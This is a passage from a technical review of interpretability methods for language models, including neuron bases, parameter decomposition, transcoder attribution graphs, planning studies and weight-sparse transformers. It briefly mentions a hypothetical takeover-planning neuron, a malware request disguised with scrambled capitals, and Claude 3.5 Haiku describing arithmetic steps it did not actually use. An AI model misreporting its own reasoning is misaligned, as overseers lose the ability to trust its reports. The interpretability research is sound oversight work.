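Nanda also worries about completeness. Hindustan Times reports his example of a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Understanding each neuron separately would not reveal this. In his essay, Cammarata instead expects each explanation to constrain its neighbours, as in a crossword, so mapping the whole network may be easier than finding the neurons for one vague concept such as deception. He calls it highly speculative that this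 could be most of what interpretability needs.

### Tests after the essay

The essay's promised technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It argues that neurons are sparse, that people can describe them concisely, and that the descriptions predict when they are active. Its tests are closer to what Nanda's objection requires. They include detecting whether a neuron is active, simulating its activations and writing new inputs for it, with random directions as a baseline. The researchers also cluster the small circuits in which a neuron takes part into "modes". For example, a neuron mostly about Colorado can have a rare second mode about tornadoes.

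The sparsity test keeps the most active neurons in each layer on each token and sets the rest to zero. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post, repeats this test on 23 open models. One of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sends each token to a few of its many "expert" sublayers. Keeping the top 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and leaving one always-on expert intact, raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. The post measures how many neurons each model needs to keep the loss increase to that same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rises about twentyfold. So larger models are sparser in relative terms, but an explanation that lists their active neurons is longer. The post has not been peer reviewed, but the measurement is simple and easy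 to repeat.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on prompts about password cracking and on prompts about the Gospels. It makes "John" more likely in both, referring to the cracking tool John the Ripper in one and the author of the fourth Gospel in the other. The neuron's automatically generated description doesn't mention John. Looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron can therefore make its role seem less coherent than it is. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, but this doesn't rule out unrelated contributions on different inputs. The researchers also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons,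 although those neurons are generally related to the fact.

### Splitting the weights

Neurons exist only in the feed-forward layers. Attention layers have no comparable unit, because a single head may do several jobs and several heads may share one. Parameter decomposition can treat both kinds of layer in the same way, because both consist largely of weight matrices. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple parts:

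W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part multiplies the direction u by the component of the incoming activation along v and adds the result to the output. If the activation has no component along v₁, the first part adds nothing, so we can delete it without changing the output on this input. The sum may have more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.

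Any matrix can be split into a sum of parts in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Suppose a 2×2 matrix copies its input unchanged, and every input has the form (a, 0) or (0, b). We could split the matrix into one part that copies the first entry and another that copies the second, so that each input uses only one part. We could also split it into parts that read and write along the two diagonals. For the input (1, 0), these parts give (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), which add up to (1, 0), but every input uses both parts. The first split is better because it uses fewer parts for each input.

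The attribution-based version of the method trains the parts to add up to the original weights, so that as few parts as possible matter on any input and each is as simple as possible. This version took too much compute to scale, since each part was as large as the entire model, and it was sensitive to its training settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less compute. It trains a second network to estimate, from 0 to 1, how important each part is on the current input. It then weakens or removes the unimportant parts by random amounts, and training penalises any change in the model's output. On toy models with known mechanisms, this version recovered the mechanisms more accurately than the attribution-based one and avoided making the learned weights too small. Other researchers used it to find induction heads, which continue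 a repeated pattern, in a transformer trained on a toy version of that task.

Random removal is a weak test, however. If one part raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, even though each part affects it. The parts are unimportant only if removing any combination of them leaves the output unchanged. There are too many combinations to try, and random samples may miss the ones that change the output.

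### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, which searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most. For a part with importance g, the adversary may multiply the part by any number between g and 1. A part with importance 1 stays as it is, and one with importance 0 can be anywhere from absent to fully present. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

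loss = output change under the worst removals found + output change under random removals + total importance + extra penalty for parts that are important often + size of whatever the parts leave out

The fourth term discourages a single part from doing two unrelated jobs. Some parts in the researchers' decompositions did one thing when the activation pointed along v and something unrelated when it pointed the opposite way, much like the two poles of a neuron. Counting important parts does not favor separating the jobs, so the fourth term adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a part's frequency of use, which does favor it.

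They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on ordinary text. The decomposition had room for 38,912 parts across 24 matrices and used about 10,000 of them. On average 205 were important at any one token.

How well those 205 explain the model depends on the test:

| What stays in the model | Prediction loss | Share of original training compute that would give the same loss |
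|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important parts, others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important parts, under various cut-offs | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The last row is the relevant one for a short explanation. In that row, the explained model is only about as good as the original was a tenth of the way through training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for GPT-4 with just one layer replaced by a dictionary of 16 million entries, though they warn against comparing such figures closely across models.

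The adversary's search tests how far the parts are from being unimportant in the strict sense. The researchers used KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes, to measure how much the output probabilities changed. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 25 after 160. They say the decomposition is not robust to a search of that length, but doubt that complete robustness would be desirable. One plausible reason is that thousands of parts each interfere a little with the rest, and a long enough search finds a combination in which these small effects add up.

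Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their parts with transcoders by replacing all four feed-forward layers at once. With each method's standard training, their parts gave lower loss at the same sparsity under all three ways of counting active units. This advantage largely reflects a difference in training, because their method optimises the final output, while transcoders normally optimise each layer's output. When the researchers matched the objectives, their method no longer did better in every comparison, but it still did better than the transcoders on a test that differed from its training.

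In attention layers, the parts usually spread over several heads, and many have a recognisable role. For example, one part of a query matrix is active on certain forms of "to be", and it combines with one part of a key matrix to detect "it" followed by such a verb. An explanation in terms of whole heads would have missed this pair. The researchers also traced how the parts combine to choose a gendered pronoun and to close brackets, and they edited some of the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

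A 67-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, the last of which is more than a hundred times larger. The decomposition uses up to 36,864 parts, with a target of 32 active on average, and is trained on 2 billion tokens. Compute requirements therefore no longer confine the method to toy models, but we can't tell from the number of active parts alone whether the inactive ones are safe to remove.

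### Which unit to use

For a behaviour that depends mainly on feed-forward layers, neurons are now the natural place to start. They require no extra training, leave no reconstruction error, and are available at every stage of the model's training. Arora and colleagues ask that anyone proposing a new dictionary method at least report how it compares with neurons. The main drawback of neurons is that a complete explanation needs many of them, and when a concept is spread over several, someone still has to work out which ones belong together. A dictionary may give that concept a single entry, at the risk of splitting or absorption. It can also describe the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special meaning.

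Parameter decomposition has the best case for attention layers and for editing weights, since it splits the model into pieces of the weights. But it has the least evidence from large models so far. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, predicts that researchers will combine parameter decomposition for attention with a method that finds multi-dimensional features in the residual stream, rather than settle on one tool. He considers the feed-forward layers fairly tractable already. Goodfire has a stake in this forecast, because its researchers wrote the "Already Clean" essay and its companion and led the work on adversarial decomposition.

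## Joining features into a circuit

After choosing neurons, dictionary entries or pieces of weight matrices as variables, researchers have to work out which ones influence which others, and how strongly. They did this first for whole attention heads and later for individual features.

### Circuits of attention heads

Activation patching, the swap described earlier, is also useful without a hypothesis about the variables. The experimenter takes two prompts that differ in one respect, copies the output of a single component from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. Repeating this for every component shows which ones matter for the model's response to the difference between the prompts.

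The best-known result is the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues described in 2023. Barez and colleagues list it among the studies that extended circuit research from image models to language models. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 3 higher than the logit for "John", but 3 lower when the second "John" in the prompt is changed to "Mary". If copying one attention head's output from the first run into the second moves the difference from −3 to 0, that head accounts for half of the 6-logit change between the runs. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and the rest copy the remaining name to the output.

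Each patch needs its own run of the network, so later researchers automated the search and used gradients to estimate the effects. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe problems that faster searching doesn't solve. A head or layer does many unrelated jobs on other texts, so knowing that it matters doesn't tell us what it contributes. Patching also doesn't usually give the connections weights that add up to the total effect. Their method, developed at Anthropic, connects features instead of heads, and most current work on feature circuits follows or adapts it.

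### A substitute model made of features

The method uses transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's features affect those in the next layer through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are active. A transcoder can replace these neurons because it predicts the feed-forward layer's output from its input, as a sum of feature vectors multiplied by their strengths.

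Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and of every later one. For the third layer, the equations are

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)
ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream at that layer, E₃ is the encoder matrix, a₃ is the list of feature strengths, and JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. The matrix D₁₃ contains the vectors that the features of layer 1 write to layer 3. Training minimises the squared difference between each layer's predicted output ŷ and its real output, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

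The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Training transcoders takes a lot of compute. The researchers estimate that training one for the 2-billion-parameter version of the open model Gemma 2 takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip, and that training a larger one for the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,800 hours.

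The cross-layer design makes the graphs shorter. Many models amplify the same information in successive layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" produces a chain of seven steps in which every feature stands for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaces this chain with features in layer 1. But it can also hide steps that the network takes. The longer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening one another in turn, which the shorter graph leaves out.

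The next step is to replace the outputs of all the feed-forward layers with the transcoder's predictions. This replacement model still runs the original attention layers, but small errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local version for each prompt they study. They add the transcoder's error at each layer back in as a constant, and they freeze the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The local model's activations and logits then match the original exactly. The added constants guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may differ from it elsewhere.

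### The weight of an edge

The attribution graph for a prompt has four kinds of node: active features (each at a particular token), the vectors of the prompt's tokens, the errors, and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's strength on this prompt and w(s → t) is the amount by which one unit of the source directly changes the target's input. The second factor is a sum over routes:

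w(s → t) = sum over routes of (output vector of s after the route) · (encoder vector of t)

A route runs up the residual stream and may pass through attention heads. Each head multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and by the attention weight between the two tokens. Routes that pass through other features don't count, because those features are nodes with their own edges.

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 4, and two heads carry its output vector to the token where a "Texas" feature is active. The first head has an attention weight of 0.5, and its matrix turns one unit of "Dallas" into a vector whose dot product with the encoder vector of "Texas" is 0.6. The second head has an attention weight of 0.1 and a dot product of −1. Then w is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.2, and the edge has a weight of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. If all the edges into "Texas" add up to 2, "Dallas" supplies 40% of its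 input.

The weights add up exactly because nothing nonlinear is left between one feature and the next. A transformer has three kinds of nonlinear operation: the neurons, the formula that turns matches between queries and keys into attention weights, and the division by a number that depends on the whole vector. The transcoder has replaced the neurons, and freezing turns the other two into multiplication by constants. What remains is multiplication and addition, so the input of every feature is precisely the sum of its incoming edges. (RelP, the scoring method for neurons in the previous section, relies on the same idea.)

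This account of the sums is exact for one prompt, but it can't be used to predict exactly what would happen if something changed. If "Dallas" fell to a strength of 2, the input of "Texas" would, by this arithmetic, fall from 2 to 1.6. But in the real network, a weaker "Dallas" might also change where the heads attend, and then the attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1 would no longer apply.

### Pruning, grouping and testing

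Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If feature B now supplies 0.5 of an output's input and feature A supplies 0.6 of B's, the path from A through B has a strength of 0.3. The influence of A is the total over all its paths to the output. With the rescaled edges in a matrix M, one formula gives the totals for every pair of nodes:

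M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that carry about 98% of the influence remaining among those nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

The researchers label each remaining feature by hand after reading the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. They then group features that play the same role in the prompt being studied. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so the researchers merge them into one node. Which features belong together depends on the purpose, and the researchers leave it to readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

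Feature labels can be wrong. For sums of two numbers below 100, the researchers could check a label by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 cases, which few other tasks allow. The plots showed that a feature they had read as "the sum ends in 5" actually stood for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the last step is to test it on the original model. The experimenter multiplies the strengths of all features in a group by some factor, often −1, and writes the changed vectors into the feed-forward outputs over a range of layers. The rest of the network then runs as usual. If the graph is right, later groups in the graph and the output should change accordingly.

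Ameisen and colleagues give several reasons to discount part of this evidence. These tests freeze attention, so one feature's direct effect on the next comes from the same vectors as the graph, and the two are almost certain to agree. Effects on later features and on the output are the real test. They also usually report the layer range that gives the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changes the answer too little, so the researchers multiply them by negative numbers instead, and they often add new features at far more than their usual strength. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. These large changes may also push activations outside their normal range, with the risks described in the section on false matches.

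### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer from similar sentences, or it could first identify the state and then its capital.

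The simplified graph has two routes that meet near the output. On one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features that make the token "Austin" more likely. On the other, features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which make the names of capitals more likely in general and also activate the "say Austin" features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes the two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, but also uses a shortcut.

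The researchers labeled and grouped the features before measuring any effects in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

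The most direct test was to replace the "Texas" node. The researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of "California" features where the first graph had "Texas". They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar replacements worked with other places, although features for places that are not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

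This is an interchange intervention on a two-step causal model:

state = the state that contains the city
answer = the capital of that state

Swapping in the "California" features made the model answer Sacramento, as expected. However, Sacramento is also the answer to the Oakland prompt they came from, so the result would have been the same if the features had represented the answer rather than the state. Taking the features from a prompt with a different question, such as one about the governor of the state containing Oakland, would distinguish the two possibilities. The suppression tests also help to distinguish them, since the model stops naming a capital when "say a capital" is suppressed. So does the finding by Arora and colleagues that changing one "say a capital" neuron often made Llama answer with the state.

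The result is also less vulnerable to parasite features than a result from Distributed Alignment Search would be, because transcoder training rewards features for reproducing the layers' outputs, not for changing the answer as a hypothesis predicts. But people chose the groups and the strengths, which gave them some freedom to find what they expected.

A graph can correctly predict which part of an answer an intervention will change but get the new value wrong. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one route that tracks the approximate size of the sum and another that works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. (When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, which they did not find in the graph.) Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends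 in 9" should give a number ending in 2, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces one token at a time, so it might write a rhyming line by choosing plausible words and looking for a rhyme only at the last one. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Haiku completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

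Tracing the graph back from "rabbit" showed that an important part of it was at the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", which fed into the choice of the last word. The graph for the earlier word "like" contained the same "rabbit" features, and suppressing them changed the wording that led to the last word to suit "habit". So the planned word influenced the words before it as well as the rhyme.

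To check the location, the researchers tried to redirect the model to the word "green" by changing features at each token in turn. This affected the last word only at the line break. They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the start of the second line in 25 other poems, and 70% of the new lines ended in that word. After a first line about falling rain, for example, the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green". However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words.

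Outsiders can't repeat these experiments because Haiku's weights aren't public. But in May 2025 Anthropic released software that makes the same kind of graph for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

### How planning changes with model size

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used these tools on five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They call something planning only if a representation of a word causes the model both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to produce a context into which the word fits (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the activations is not enough. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", but it would probably write "is" next even if it didn't.

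Their simplest task is choosing between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because the word that follows is "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the models in between improved steadily with size. On a similar task, which asked how many dogs remain when 4 of 5 have left, smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

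The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", which fed into features that make "an" more likely. Setting the planned-word features to zero made correct uses of "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, perhaps because the models write "a" by default.

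Hanna and Ameisen also considered a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features happen to point in nearly the same direction as the output vector for "an". When they froze all other features, leaving only this direct route, the effect became much smaller. The "accountant" features therefore work largely through the intermediate features, as the graph shows.

In couplets, the largest model found a full rhyme about 60% of the time. In its graphs, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active near the end of the second line and make the model attend to the end of the first line and bring forward the sound it has to match. When the researchers replaced the features for that sound at the end of the first line, the 14-billion-parameter model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. They found no clear backward planning, because the words leading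 up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. A few couplets did contain features for a specific upcoming word. Adding these features to ordinary stories sometimes made the larger models write a whole phrase that fit the word, such as "in the night".

In this family, both kinds of planning increase with model size, and forward planning appears first. The study cannot show whether Haiku plans further ahead because of its size, its training or something else. The study's software also missed some rhyme features, which could make planning look weaker than it is.

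### How often the graphs succeed

The published examples were chosen from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is their own judgement rather than a measured score. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often the full replacement model, without prompt-specific corrections, chose the same next token as the original. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, it did so on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The set contained only prompts that the original model completes correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the most predictable tokens. The figure may not hold for Haiku, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of about 22%, compared with about 12% for the smaller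 model.

In a graph, this error appears as nodes that influence other nodes but have no inputs and no meaning. Sometimes they hide all the steps that researchers want to see. In one case, Haiku refused a request for malware even though the request was disguised with scrambled capital letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

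They also ablated single features on 20 prompts and compared the effects with the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect in the original model. Agreement was reasonable one layer after a change but much worse many layers later. A later section covers how to score an explanation as a whole.

The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature can matter because something has suppressed it. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a graph would have to include these inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This method requires knowing which prompts to compare.

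### Why attention goes where it does

Freezing the attention weights makes the edges exact, but it also treats those weights as given. The graph can therefore show what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the source token.

An attribution graph doesn't explain why the model attends to one token rather than another, and sometimes that is the main thing to explain. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because an induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies what came next. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction. Similarly, when Haiku has to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, the graph traces the answer "B" back to features on the tokens after "(B)" but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen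 and colleagues found three features that seem to mark a correct option, and interventions showed that they matter. How these features direct attention is still conjecture.

In principle, features can explain attention too. Before the exponential and the rescaling that turn scores into weights, a head's score for an earlier token is

score = sum over pairs (j, k) of fⱼ × fₖ × s(j, k)

Here fⱼ is the strength of feature j at the current token, fₖ is the strength of feature k at the earlier token, and s(j, k) is a fixed number determined by the head's query and key matrices. The number of feature pairs makes this difficult. With 100 features active at each token, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens. The computation that determines where to attend may also be spread over several heads.

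In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) turn pairs of input features into readable rules for GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each attention head and looked for the pairs that activate the autoencoder's features. A "skip-gram" rule has the form "if a Canadian city is followed later by the word *speaks*, expect *English*". An "absence" rule suppresses a feature, such as the one for *English* when the city is Montreal.

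These rules can interact. Suppose that at the word "speaks" a head attends equally to every city mentioned in the text, and that Toronto contributes 2 to an "English" feature and Montreal contributes −2. Toronto alone gives 2. One mention of each gives 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so Montreal cancels Toronto's effect. Two mentions of Toronto and one of Montreal give about 0.67. The result depends on which city occurs more often, which Friedman and colleagues call a counting rule. Someone who reads only the texts that activate the "English" feature most strongly would be unlikely to discover Montreal's role.

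For most of the features tested, about 100 skip-gram rules gave a good description, though the rules worked less well in later layers. A rule counted as right if it distinguished the texts on which a feature was most active from texts on which it was inactive, which is easier than predicting how active the feature is on every text. Absence rules are common even in the first layer, although the paper gives several different figures for how common.

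These rules describe single heads in a small, old model, and nobody has yet shown that they can fill the gap in a graph for a model like Haiku. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition offers another approach, since it splits the query and key matrices themselves.

### Collecting nodes automatically

Grouping features by hand is slow, and larger transcoders make it slower because their features are more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A node labelled "say *during*" must therefore contain different features on different prompts. The team tried clustering features by their output vectors and by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

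Hanna and Ameisen automated part of the work by writing a rule for each group. In the task with articles, a feature belongs to the planned word if it is active on the last token of the prompt and either makes that word (or its beginning) more likely or has the word in at least five of the ten texts that activate it most. The rule found much the same features as a search by hand and let them run their tests on every prompt in the set. A similar rule for rhyming sounds usually selected the right features but missed many others. Such rules can only find members of a group that somebody has already thought of. Tigges and colleagues cluster neuron circuits into "modes" without defining the groups in advance, but their method groups the different uses of one neuron, not the different features that do the same job on one prompt.

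## Training a network that is sparse from the start

The methods described so far are attempts to recover a causal model from a network that has already been trained. A researcher who can train a new network can instead impose constraints from the start that favour a small causal model. However, the new network may be less capable, and an explanation of it may not apply to the networks people already use.

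### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. This method limits the number of connections in the network, whereas sparse autoencoders limit how many features are active at once. A neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream. With only a few connections per neuron, the network is less able to spread one concept over many coordinates, and a person can follow each connection.

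After every training step, the software keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. All weights can be nonzero at first, but the share allowed to be nonzero shrinks steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at most points in the network, which helped a little. They added one dense table that records which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights don't need to store this information.

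### Pruning a circuit for each task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. In one, it should write `.add` after a variable that holds a set and `+=` after one that holds a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

Each part, or node, is a single neuron, a single coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or a single coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has a switch that, when off, fixes the node's activation at its average over the training text. An optimiser sets the switches to minimise a weighted sum of the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The target loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The switches are the same for every prompt and token, so the resulting circuit covers the whole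 task, whereas an attribution graph covers one prompt.

A circuit's size is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights between its nodes. The sparse model might have smaller circuits only because it predicts Python less well, so Gao and colleagues compared it with a dense model that predicts Python about equally well, and pruned both in the same way. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. Removing only the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the task.

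### How the model closes a quotation

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The model's vocabulary joins each mark to the neighbouring bracket, so after `("` it has to write `")`, and after `('` it has to write `')`. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works like this:

1. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on both opening tokens. It detects that a string has opened.
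2. A second neuron in that layer is positive on `("` and negative on `('`. It records the type of mark.
3. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to wherever the detector is large.
4. The head copies the type to the last token. A positive value makes `")` more likely and a negative one makes `')` more likely.

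Suppose the detector is 1 at the opening token and 0 at the ten tokens after it, and the query is 5. The attention scores are then 5 and 0, so the opening token gets a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10), or 94%. If the type is +1 for double marks and −1 for single ones, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines the answer. Unlike an attribution graph, this account explains why the head attends to the opening token.

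The researchers tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all the training text. This raised the prediction loss by less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did. They also checked how nodes behave outside the task. Across all kinds of code, one coordinate that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. But they chose this example for its clarity, and not every node is as easy to interpret. The two neurons, the key and the value have 41 edges in all, and the circuit explains only 9 of them.

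A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and another applies a threshold to the average. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold between them separates nested lists from flat ones. However, two brackets in 40 tokens give only 0.05. The circuit implies that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and that a stray bracket in an earlier comment will make a flat list look nested. The full model makes both mistakes. Dense models of similar ability are vulnerable too, which suggests that they count brackets in a similar way.

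The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple, and interpreted them by hand. Each circuit took about a day of work.

### Pruning can invent a circuit

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment on short English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result was mixed on the third. But the pruning method could also find circuits for things the model doesn't do. Drori made up a nonsense task in which a sentence about a man should continue with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". About 30 nodes were enough to do this task correctly more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for choosing between "he" and "she".

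Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be a pronoun for Leo, the first person named. If every sentence used for pruning has one man and one woman, a circuit can get the pronoun right either by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the opposite-gender rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that follows that rule and fails when both people have the same gender. Some nodes also changed meaning once the rest of the network was removed.

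The likely reason, according to a commenter on Drori's post, is that the optimiser can remove important nodes whose effects cancel. The commenter recommends random or adversarial removal, which parameter decomposition already uses. Drori criticises the pruning, not sparse training. The criticism also applies less to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gives smaller and possibly less faithful circuits. The evidence for the quotation circuit goes beyond its size, since the researchers also tested its nodes by patching and examined them on ordinary code. The 16-fold average, however, rests on pruning alone and does not measure how much easier the model is to understand.

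### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because the fastest units on an H100 chip, which are about 16 times faster than the rest, multiply full blocks of numbers and gain nothing from zeros scattered at random. Gao and colleagues think better software can narrow the gap, but that sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones. They conclude that nobody will be able to train a frontier model this way.

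For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. But the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed that limit as a challenge in November 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses sparse models with about 416 million weights for steps in mathematical proofs, but even its sparsest version has about 42 million nonzero weights, a tenth of the total.

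Circuits for harder tasks are also messier. The six coordinates in the simplified bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the researchers left out of the description have another 1,217. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) made some progress on these parts by testing weights one at a time. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have an explanation of their own, far more than in dense models.

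### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

Even if sparse models need too much compute to replace dense ones, they might still help to explain them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the sparse model's back into the dense model's. The training aims to make these translations accurate, and to make a run that starts in one model and switches to the other partway through produce nearly the same output as the dense model.

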